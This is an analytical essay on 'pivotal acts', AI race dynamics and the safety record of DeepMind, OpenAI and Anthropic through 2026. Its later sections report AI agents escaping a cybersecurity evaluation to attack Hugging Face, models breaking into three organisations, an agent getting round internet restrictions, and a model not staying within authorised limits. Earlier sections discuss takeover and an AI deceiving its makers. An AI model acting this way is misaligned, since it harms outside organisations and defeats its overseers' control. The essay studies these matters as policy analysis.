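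He uses the example because he believes every real candidate is outside the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable, and will stay there. He therefore chose something slightly harder than necessary, so that he could truthfully deny proposing it. The example shows roughly how powerful an AI would have to be to prevent anyone else from destroying the world within the next few years.

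Yudkowsky also uses the example to test proposals for making AI safe. He asks whether the method would work on a system capable of shutting down all the GPUs in the world. He finds that many clever proposals fail at once, either because the resulting system would be too weak for the task or because a system that strong would not be easy to align.

The example has worked less well as public communication. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch quotes the passage and says he is somewhat unsure whether Yudkowsky was advising AGI developers to plan on destroying other people's chips, but that people could certainly read it that way. If a careful reader inside the field was unsure, a rival company or a foreign government could easily take it for a plan.

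### An AI that could do it could also kill everyone

The main technical objection to a pivotal act comes from Yudkowsky himself. A system strong enough to stop every other AI project in the world could also do catastrophic harm if its aims are wrong. He compares such a system to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only as long as its designers' precautions keep working.

Developers also couldn't test a pivotal act in the ordinary way. They can train and correct a weaker system thousands of times because its mistakes are survivable. But they would then have to trust that whatever made it safe would still work in a far more capable system, doing something it had never done before. *AGI Ruin* points out that nobody can make a thousand failed attempts at such an act, if only because other people would notice the first one.

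Despite this, Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success. He would accept an AGI that could carry out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This follows from his very low estimate of humanity's chances otherwise. Suppose that the act always works if the AI is aligned, that everyone dies if it isn't, and that the only alternative is never to use the AI. Using it then improves humanity's chances if the AI is more likely to be aligned than humanity is to survive without it. A developer who puts humanity's chance of surviving without the AI at 5% should use it even if she thinks it is 90% likely to kill everyone, while one who puts that chance at 50% should refuse unless she thinks the AI is more likely than not to be aligned.

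In practice, she could also wait. If six more months of work would raise the probability of alignment from 10% to 30%, waiting is better unless she thinks a rival has at least a two in three chance of destroying the world in the meantime. Even a pessimist would need strong reasons to think the risk was that high, but a team that had spent years preparing to act first might not judge it calmly.

The unilateralist's curse makes this worse. If several groups have powerful AIs, the group that most overestimates the safety of its own system is the most likely to act.

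### Harm from the intention alone

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after one group has built a safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe one that causes it. But in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he argues that a group that plans to shut down its rivals by force does harm long before it can carry out the plan. By force he means anything that violates, or threatens to violate, other people's property or the ordinary norms of public communication, even if it injures no one.

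Such a group would have to hire people willing to take, or at least tolerate, a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Critch expects them to distrust neighbouring institutions and to be bad at cooperating in good faith, so other organisations would stop wanting to work with them. He thinks trust inside the group would suffer too. As the group grew, its members would know each other less well, and some would leave for other employers. A new recruit who questioned the plan might look like an outsider who could betray it.

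If the group obtained a powerful technology, its members would also feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut them down or prepare a defence. Critch thinks this pressure would make it hard to stop them from acting rashly and increasing the danger.

Rivals that learn of the plan, perhaps from former employees, would also have reason to fear for their property and even their staff's physical safety, since an attack on their equipment might go wrong. They would have a new reason to finish first, because the winner expects to control the future and impose its own theory of safety. Both effects push companies to take more risks, so the plan speeds up the race even if nobody carries it out. Critch adds in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that the head of a company planning a pivotal act would have cause to worry about its own developers. People willing to violate other companies'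 boundaries for the greater good might one day steal a copy of the AI and use it against their employer.

These are predictions, and Critch names no organisation that tried this and suffered for it. Still, the mechanism is familiar from arms races, and it doesn't require malice, because a company that hears of a plan to disable it cannot safely assume that the planners will change their minds.

One commenter on the second post thought that the group's initial attitude hardly mattered. In the commenter's view, an aligned AGI would understand the situation better than its makers, so it would talk them out of a pivotal act if it was a bad idea and into one if it was a good idea. Rivals could foresee this, so they would have no special reason to fear a group that announced such a plan. This argument depends on rivals trusting an AI nobody has built yet, made by people who have told them they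 may attack. And even if the AGI gave excellent advice, the advice would come too late to undo years of racing and distrust.

An example with made-up numbers shows why these early harms matter. Suppose a group has a 20% chance of reaching AGI first, its AGI has a 25% chance of being aligned if it does, and the act then has a 50% chance of working. The plan can rescue humanity in at most 2.5% of cases, but the group's rivals react to it in every case where they find out. If the baseline chance of survival is 5%, their reaction would have to halve it to cancel the benefit. If the baseline is 50%, cutting it by one-twentieth, to 47.5%, would be enough. Someone who thinks humanity has a reasonable chance should therefore take Critch's warning much more seriously than someone who thinks it has almost none.

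Jokes can do some of the same damage. Critch had often heard people at events say that an AI laboratory should melt all the world's chip factories as soon as it had AGI. Some admitted when pressed that they were exaggerating, but at least a dozen people he had met were serious about forcible pivotal acts. He thought such talk could frighten outsiders who couldn't tell the exaggerations from the serious proposals.

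### Who should be able to shut AI down

Critch also thinks the argument for a pivotal act contains a logical mistake. Even if somebody must stop unsafe projects, it does not follow that the first group with AGI must do it, or must use the AGI to do it. A company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI. It can demonstrate these to neutral, influential people who had not believed they were possible, and those people can then help bring in regulation.

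He separates two ideas that people often confuse. He thinks humanity should have some emergency means of shutting down dangerous AI, for example if a system escapes onto the internet or a country develops one recklessly, and he would prefer a method that disables hardware without wider destruction. But he opposes AGI developers planning to build and use it themselves, because an AI company is an interested party and its AI might be deceiving it in ways the company does not understand.

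Critch proposes an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. A pivotal outcome is a large change that puts humanity on a safer course. One institution might bring it about in a single act, or many institutions might each contribute a part, which he calls a pivotal process. His example is an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet with a network of devices that would physically shut down any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. Building it would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if various states and companies designed and installed different parts of it in their own territories. He argues that the process would be safer because it wouldn't change the whole world at once, and easier because it wouldn't constantly alarm everyone else, though he does not claim that humanity will manage it.

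Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the example sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked what Critch meant by "way more secure", who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He suggested that the scheme needed something like a global dictatorship, and asked how sure anyone could be that such a regime would stay friendly to its citizens. He said he had chosen to talk about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such measures are.

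Other commenters found practical problems. A hardware and software engineer argued that people exaggerate how easily an attacker can break into a well-designed system, and sketched how he would protect this one. But he was not convinced that "evidence of a rogue AI" described any behaviour a machine could detect. False alarms would destroy innocent people's equipment, possibly in another country, while a system too slow to raise the alarm would miss a rogue AI.

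Yudkowsky was right that the example is drastic, but that does not settle the dispute. Critch had asked readers to assume the outcome would work so that he could discuss who should bring it about. Several governments enforcing a public rule would still use coercion, but a rival company could see the rule coming, argue about it and comply with it, which it could not do with a secret plan. However, any major state whose help the public process needs could block it.

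### Whether institutions would listen

Critch's hopes depend on evidence persuading people with power, and many pessimists doubt that it would. One commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* thought this was the biggest disagreement. People who talk about pivotal acts imagine a world like the present one, where they worry about AGI and most other organisations don't. Telling them that this is the United Nations' job doesn't help if they can't make the United Nations care. On this view, they have considered persuasion and expect it to fail, so they haven't made the logical mistake that Critch describes.

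Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who is more optimistic than Yudkowsky, shares some of this doubt. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he says that even if people came to agree that powerful AI was dangerous, there is a good chance the world would respond completely unproductively.

Events since then partly support both sides. Axios' *First look* (July 2026) described a Trump administration that had only just come around to the idea of AI safety and a Congress that was still gridlocked. Political leaders can change their minds, as Critch expected, but they may do so late and without passing laws. The doubters would need to show that such changes will never be enough, which is harder than showing that they are slow.

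Another commenter described a trade-off in which a group needs less political power the more technical ability it has. Only a group with unlimited amounts of one could do without the other, so any realistic plan needs some of both. On this view, a group could use a fairly weak AI to support a policy that governments already partly wanted, and would not need an AI capable of overpowering them all. Yudkowsky would answer that such a modest plan will not stop the last few developers.

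### Whether the subject should be taboo

In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to what he saw as an attempt to make pivotal acts unmentionable. He argued that if there were a 10% chance that humanity would need a pivotal act, a taboo would slightly improve the odds in the case where no act was needed but give up on the case where one was. He also thought disaster was more likely if people rushed into such an act at the last minute than if they had discussed it openly for decades. He wanted researchers to look for acts that were less destructive and easier to align than burning GPUs, and to choose a pivotal process if that turned out to be the best option.

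Bensinger also distinguished between reducing the harm a project does and making the world safer. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, he said, American regulators blocked tests for the disease. This reduced the harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did far more harm. A careful AI project that avoids drastic action may likewise do less harm itself but leave the world in greater danger. He expected careful projects to already be slower than careless ones, so he did not want to slow them further with more steps and committees once they had an AGI.

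His opponent in that discussion thought both sides were reasoning from prior beliefs about how change happens. Someone who expects sudden jumps in AI will look for a sudden solution, and a very high estimate of doom makes gambles attractive. Bensinger saw a pivotal act as "a very specific key" for a very specific lock, and rejected the comparison with a desperate gamble. But a plan that may fail, cannot be repeated and could kill everyone is a high-variance bet, however precisely its designers believe it fits the problem.

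The two men found some common ground. The critic gave a planned pivotal act a 2–5% chance of being the solution, and Bensinger gave pivotal processes about the same. Bensinger proposed that each publicly encourage people to take the other's option seriously. The critic did not think the taboo was strong on LessWrong, where he found people more often dismissed gentle proposals as naive. In the discussion under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, he compared AI safety to nuclear power station safety, where a heroic rescue may occasionally prevent a disaster but most of the safety comes from many layers of ordinary protection. Bensinger answered that AGI is too new for us to learn much about it from general rules about complex systems.

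Most of the harms on Critch's list come from founding an organisation to carry out a drastic act, not from studying one, so Bensinger can be right about open discussion and Critch can be right about intentions. Discussion still has risks, though. Another commenter on the processes post feared that if many people in AI safety advocated pivotal acts, AI developers would stop trusting the whole community, and it would lose the influence it needs.

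### A pivotal act might buy little time

Stopping rival projects would only give people an uncertain amount of time to work out how to build safe AI. Other groups could rebuild their equipment, and they would still know what they had learned. To keep them from starting again, whoever carried out the act would have to keep watching them, perhaps for decades, which would turn an emergency measure into a permanent system of control.

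A group that had stopped all its rivals could still run short of time. Its members might disagree about what a more powerful AI should be for, and a faction that feared losing the argument might launch its own version early. Outside governments would press for a share of control. A public impatient for cures and wealth might not accept a long wait. If the group gave in before anyone had solved alignment or agreed on what the AI should do, it would make the fatal mistake that the pivotal act was meant to stop others from making.

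Defenders can reply that even a short delay is valuable if there is a plan for using it. In the discussion of *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, one of them gave the example of a second plan that would secure a good future if humanity survived for six years after AGI arrived. An act that provided those six years would then be enough. But he accepted that the second plan was essential, and said he preferred acts that let people delay for as long as they need, since forecasts of how quickly anyone will solve a new problem are unreliable.

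### Using a lead in 2025 and 2026

In 2022 Critch was relieved that the successful AI companies, including DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not seem to want to shut down their rivals by force. More recent arguments for using a lead in AI mostly concern states. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) assumes that a US government project would aim to reach AGI before the country's adversaries, and says it is essential to prevent autocratic states from using AI to dominate the world. This partly resembles the older idea, because a trusted party gets there first and prevents others from using AI in a dangerous way. But the paper also urges the project's leaders to remain willing to give up on building AGI quickly if they find compelling evidence that they cannot do it safely, and to prepare for an emergency pause and for diplomacy with adversaries.

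*Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes racing but sets out the arguments for it. One is that AI may begin to speed up AI research, so that a developer with a small lead soon gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome any opponent. That advantage would also make a pivotal act possible. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes the dilemma that would follow. An AGI powerful enough to dominate humanity may take over if it is misaligned. If it is aligned, the people who control it may have far more power than any present technology could give them. So even a pivotal act that went as planned would leave everyone else dependent on the restraint of a few people, with no reliable way to remove them from power.

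MIRI's recent proposals take a different approach from pivotal acts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) advises that a US national AI project should turn away from racing and work towards a long moratorium on dangerous AI development. It presents this as a major difference from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in *Situational Awareness* that the United States should stay ahead. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), rests on the judgement that developers are unlikely to solve the central problem of alignment before they build the first superintelligence. If so, the first group to build it will not have an aligned AI with which to stop the others. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (June 2026) reported on a public event planned as a debate over whether superintelligence should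 be banned.

A worldwide halt, the exception Yudkowsky allowed for in the second step of his argument, is closer in form to Critch's pivotal process than to a pivotal act. It would still need enforcement, and his questions about what happens to countries that refuse also apply.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of rapid AI progress, also wants an agreement between the major powers. According to Axios, he and his co-authors recommended in July 2026 that companies in several countries develop AI slowly and openly instead of racing in secret. The companies would disclose everything except the trained models so that outsiders could check their work. This would give up much of the secrecy and surprise that a pivotal act depends on.

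Some people inside AI labs doubt that anyone could use a lead safely now. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes an Anthropic employee who believed the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one. In a similar debate inside OpenAI that September, one participant said no lab had solved alignment.

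## Founding AI companies to reach advanced AI first and safely

A pivotal act requires a careful group to reach AGI before everyone else. The founders of several AI companies had a milder hope, that if somebody was going to build AGI anyway, it would be people who took the dangers seriously. This bet has the longest record of any in the field. Only some of the founders were pessimists in the full sense of expecting catastrophe by default. Others mainly feared that the wrong person would control AGI, and one important early investor worried that it would arrive too late.

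### From the Singularity Institute to DeepMind

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed MIRI, in 2000, according to a profile in TIME (2023). The institute originally set out to build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky at first assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be good. Within a few years he decided this was wrong, and the institute's aim became "Friendly AI", a system whose designers made its goals safe before switching it on. The institute never came close to building one and turned to mathematical theory.

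The institute had more influence through the people it brought together. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a London neuroscientist and former games designer, gave a talk about AGI at its conference, the Singularity Summit. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted one minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the event. Yudkowsky helped introduce them, according to Alton's *The end is nigh*. Hassabis's new company, DeepMind, later raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. When Google bought DeepMind for about $600 million in January 2014, Thiel's fund owned 27% of the shares and Hassabis owned 21%, based on the share counts in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*.

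Thiel was not a pessimist about AI. He had told the 2009 summit that his biggest fear was that the Singularity, the expected explosion of machine intelligence, would take too long to arrive. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, did fear AI. He had been a sceptic until a four-hour conversation with Yudkowsky at an airport restaurant in March 2009, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). Tallinn joined DeepMind's board, but his fund invested after the first round and ended up with only about 1% of the company. So most of the early money that DeepMind found through a safety organisation's conference came from Thiel, who wanted AGI sooner.

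DeepMind's founders tried to keep control of what they built. Hodson describes a contract, signed in the year before the sale, that would give an Ethics Board, rather than Google, control of any core AGI technology. Neither company published the board members' names, though one source told him that all three founders were members. There is no public record of the board using its power. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind more legal independence, and in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

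### OpenAI and the fear of Google

The next company, OpenAI, began as a response to this one. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" with a non-profit structure. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the email, which became public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

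Altman's plans included safeguards. In June he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and that the researchers' financial rewards should not depend on what they built. In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

The same emails show the pressure to compete. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google's or Facebook's spending. On launch day in December, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff huge counteroffers, and he suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI had to hire the best people in the world or lose.

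The openness in OpenAI's name was partly tactical. When a correspondent warned Musk that giving AI away could increase the danger, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, agreed that the company should become less open as it got closer to AGI. He thought it was fine not to share the science, although sharing it helped with recruitment in the meantime.

The founders soon began to fear one another as well. In September 2017, in a message reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman told Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his worry that Hassabis might create one, so they objected to a company structure that would let Musk do the same. They also asked Altman in that message whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk answered that he would stop funding them unless they committed to staying. OpenAI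 later claimed that he left because he did not get majority ownership and full control. Musk sued in 2024, alleging that the company had abandoned its mission and become beholden to Microsoft, its largest investor (Fortune, 2024). Both sides chose their evidence with a court case in mind, but throughout the emails the founders worried much more about a rival's power than about a machine nobody could control.

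Fear of Google is enough to explain OpenAI's founding, though Altman has also credited Yudkowsky, a leading pessimist. In February 2023 Altman posted on Twitter that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Alton confirms part of the claim, quoting Altman's description of Yudkowsky as "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. But Altman was needling a prominent critic, and the 2015 emails never mention Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky considers the founding a disaster, and has said that nothing else Musk has done could make up for the damage it did to humanity's chances.

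### Anthropic and its reluctant investor

In 2021 Dario Amodei, who had led much of OpenAI's work on large language models, founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several other colleagues. According to Semafor, they left OpenAI partly because they did not believe it was focused enough on safety. Tallinn led the company's first major funding round, which raised $124 million.

He had doubts from the beginning. He was glad to see a company focus on safety, but he also called it "proliferation", because another competitor might speed everyone up. His policy was to invest so as to displace investors who did not care about the danger, and he had put more than $100 million into over a hundred start-ups. By April 2023 he thought the policy had failed. He still considered Anthropic much more safety-conscious than any other laboratory he had seen, but he was not sure that it, or anyone, should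 be doing such work. He was disappointed that the company had not signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause (Anthropic said it does not sign petitions). He now wanted governments to limit the computing power developers could use to train a model.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical version of Tallinn's worry about proliferation. In its model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

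A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth se, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is that the team may win anyway, which happens with probability 1/n, and then runs an extra risk of ε. The two balance when

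s = μ/(en)

or at s = 1 if that formula gives more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. A third team raises it to 67%, and with five teams it is 80%. If enmity is only 0.5, two teams take full precautions and there is no risk at all, but a third team brings it to 33%.

Knowledge of teams' capabilities usually increases the risk of disaster. A team that privately learns it is weak has a reason to cut corners. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team's safety level, s, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The runner-up could win by lowering its own safety to s − Δ, but it has no reason to do so if winning that way is worth no more to it than letting the leader win, which it values at s(1 − e). The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is at least e. The table shows the chance of disaster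 for μ = 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Three teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Three teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Only their own | 67% | 75% | 56% | 63% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 75% | 42% | 53% |

More teams generally mean more danger, but adding teams can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, adding a third team lowers the risk from 4.7% to 3.1%.

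Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce the danger by merging, building trust or agreeing on common aims. OpenAI included a version of this in its 2018 charter, committing to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to AGI before it did. But OpenAI's founders had started the company because they did not trust the people most likely to reach AGI first, so in the model's terms they began with high enmity (e).

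### When a careful newcomer makes the race more dangerous

All the teams in that model are alike, so it does not directly cover a company founded to be safer than the others, but it can easily be extended to one. In the first case, with two teams, μ = 1, e = 1, and no team aware of any team's capability, including its own, each team sets its safety equal to its chance of winning. Each team's safety is therefore 0.5, and the total risk is 50%.

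Now add a third team that fixes its level of safety in advance and does not lower it under pressure. If it has a chance w of winning, each of the original teams is left with a chance of (1 − w)/2 and lowers its safety to match. They have less to lose by being reckless, because they are less likely to be the ones who build the AI. If r is the newcomer's own risk of disaster, the total risk becomes

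½(1 − w²) + wr

This is above 50%, and the newcomer makes the race more dangerous, whenever its own risk (r) is more than half its chance of winning (w).

| Newcomer's safety | Its chance of winning | Safety of each original team | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No newcomer | – | 0.50 | 50.0% |
| 1.0 | 3.7% | 0.48 | 49.9% |
| 0.8 | 9.3% | 0.45 | 51.4% |
| 0.6 | 17.8% | 0.41 | 55.5% |
| 0.33 (same as the others) | 33.3% | 0.33 | 66.7% |

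A perfectly careful newcomer does almost no good because it almost never wins. A newcomer with a 20% risk leaves the world slightly worse off, even though its rivals' risk is about 55%. If the newcomer were skilled enough to win a third of the time without giving up any safety, it would reduce the total risk as long as its own risk was below 16.7%. At zero risk, it would bring the total down to 44.4%. This is roughly the argument for a safety-minded company to stay at the frontier, though the requirement is demanding.

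The model leaves out safety-minded founders' main hope, which is to change how other teams behave. A newcomer might invent precautions that rivals could copy without giving anything up, or persuade a government to impose the same rules on everyone. The result also assumes the greatest enmity between teams that the model allows. So it doesn't show that Anthropic made things worse, but it does mean that being safer than one's competitors is not enough, and that the benefit has to come mostly from influencing others.

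### Five days in November 2023

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI, an unusual safeguard against the company's own ambitions. The directors had a duty to the mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive at any time.

On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, removed Altman. The board said it did so because he had not been "consistently candid" with it, which hindered it in doing its job, but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over temporarily. Brockman, whom the board had removed as its chairman, resigned the same day, as did several senior researchers.

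Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The talks failed on Sunday night, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory.

On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. The employees also claimed in the letter that the directors had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission.

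By Wednesday 22 November Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats on the board, while D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded another company, Safe Superintelligence. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's alignment team with him, resigned the same week, complaining that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic.

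The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make anyone work for his replacement. Microsoft could offer the staff jobs and computing power, so closing OpenAI might only have moved the same people to a company without a non-profit board. The employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

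The episode is an imperfect test of whether a board could stop a dangerous project, because the directors were not trying to halt a particular model and they asked the staff to accept a drastic decision without evidence. A board that published proof of an immediate danger might get more support. But the attempt did backfire on its supporters. Three of the four directors who had voted for it lost their seats as a result, and later boards could see what might happen if they tried the same thing.

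While Altman was out, the directors also approached Amodei about replacing him and merging the two companies, but Amodei declined. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers, among other remedies, because each one removes a competitor. But a merger is hard to arrange between groups that separated because they did not trust each other.

### Whether safety was the motive

Many people took the dismissal for a revolt by safety advocates. Geoffrey Hinton, who had taught Sutskever but was not on the board, said on winning the Nobel Prize in 2024 that he was particularly proud that one of his students had fired Altman (Hetzner, 2024, *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he's proud*). Hinton added that Altman had turned out to care much less about safety than about profit.

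People closer to the decision described it differently. Soon after his appointment, Shear said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. OpenAI's new board later commissioned an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, and the company released only a summary, in March 2024. The summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

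Toner gave a more detailed account in May 2024. She said that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. If she is right, the board dismissed Altman over his honesty, which mattered so much because the board could not oversee safety without accurate information. Her account is consistent with both the WilmerHale summary and the belief that the directors were partly concerned about safety. It does not support the story that they had seen a frightening new system and tried to stop it.

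### Promises and pauses in 2026

Anthropic relied more on a written policy than on a board. From September 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic removed that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

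This is close to the race model's prediction that, when everyone's capability is public, the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic can reasonably argue that if one company paused, less careful ones would take the lead. But anyone who had supported the company because of the pledge now had less reason to, and the reasoning behind the change was already available in 2023. A promise that binds a company only while it is comfortably ahead gives no protection in a close race, when people would need it most.

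Both companies did hold back later that year, but only after serious incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed until 28 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

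On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. He committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators whatever other companies did. Altman agreed with the general aim and promised that OpenAI would accept them too, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (September 2026). Later that month, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of one of them, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

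These decisions carry some weight, because giving up a release costs money and a company that followed the model's logic exactly would not have done it. Altman also matched Amodei's commitment quickly, which is how a safety-minded competitor is supposed to influence the others. But the companies chose when to stop and can choose when to restart, and they paused only after real break-ins. So far they have only promised the evaluators, whose value will depend on what they may see, what they may publish and whether they can delay a release. An agreement between two companies also does not bind the rest. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown, although Meta had delayed a model of its own.

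### Did these companies help?

Defenders of this strategy share Altman's 2015 premise that somebody would have built advanced AI anyway. Google already had the money, the computers and many of the best researchers. If its competitors had been a hedge fund or a military contractor, the people running the leading laboratories might now dismiss the risk of extinction as science fiction. Instead, several leaders of these laboratories have publicly warned about it. A company at the frontier can also study the most capable systems directly, which outsiders often cannot do.

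The best evidence for this view is how far some of Anthropic's practices have spread. OpenAI released a similar framework a few months after Anthropic published its scaling policy, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. California and New York later passed laws requiring large developers to publish broadly similar safety plans. Outside critics probably could not have produced a template that Anthropic's competitors adopted so quickly. Anthropic also held back its chatbot, Claude, in 2022 to work on safety, according to Semafor, even though an early release might have made it famous.

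That delay also supports the other side of the argument. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the public race began without Claude. Google had built comparable chatbots but had been reluctant to release them. Its managers reportedly declared a "code red", and the company announced a rival product within about ten weeks. Nadella said publicly that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance. OpenAI was founded to keep AGI out of Google's hands, yet its decision to release ChatGPT is one of the clearest cases of one company speeding up another.

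Critics also point out that concern about one AI company has repeatedly led to the founding of another. The safety movement's contacts helped to fund DeepMind, fear of DeepMind led to OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI led to Anthropic. Musk founded xAI in 2023 and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, each presenting his company as a better way to build the same technology. Every founder could say that adding another careful team would improve the odds of a safe outcome. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, because any one group that trusts itself more than the others can add a competitor that nobody can later remove.

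Competition then made it harder for the companies to hold back, because a safety company that needs billions of dollars has to promise its investors that it will win. Many early supporters of Anthropic understood that it would avoid pushing the frontier forward. But in a 2023 pitch to investors, which TechCrunch obtained, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. In March 2024 it released a model that beat OpenAI's best on many standard tests.

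### Why the counterfactual is hard to settle

Judging the bet requires estimating what would have happened without it, and the answer differs for each company. Without OpenAI, Google might have waited another year or two to release its chatbots. But Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and anyone with enough computers could have scaled it up. Without DeepMind, OpenAI might not have existed, though Hassabis could have found another investor for DeepMind. His year of trying to reach Thiel suggests that there were not many. If Amodei's group had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it safer from the inside or helped it move even faster.

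The harm done by a given amount of acceleration is also unclear. Altman argued in early 2023 that an early start could be safer, because AI would improve gradually while chips were still scarce, giving society time to adapt. A later start might have meant a more sudden jump, because huge data centres would already exist. The argument has some merit, but newspapers reported a year later that he was seeking trillions of dollars to build more chip factories, which would remove the scarcity his argument relied on.

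Testimony does not help much in judging whether these companies made AI safer, since nearly all the witnesses have an interest in the answer. Founders want to believe they improved matters, and disappointed investors and former employees may exaggerate the companies' effects. The public concern that followed ChatGPT can be counted as a harm or a benefit, because it brought money into the industry and also made politicians take the risk seriously for the first time.

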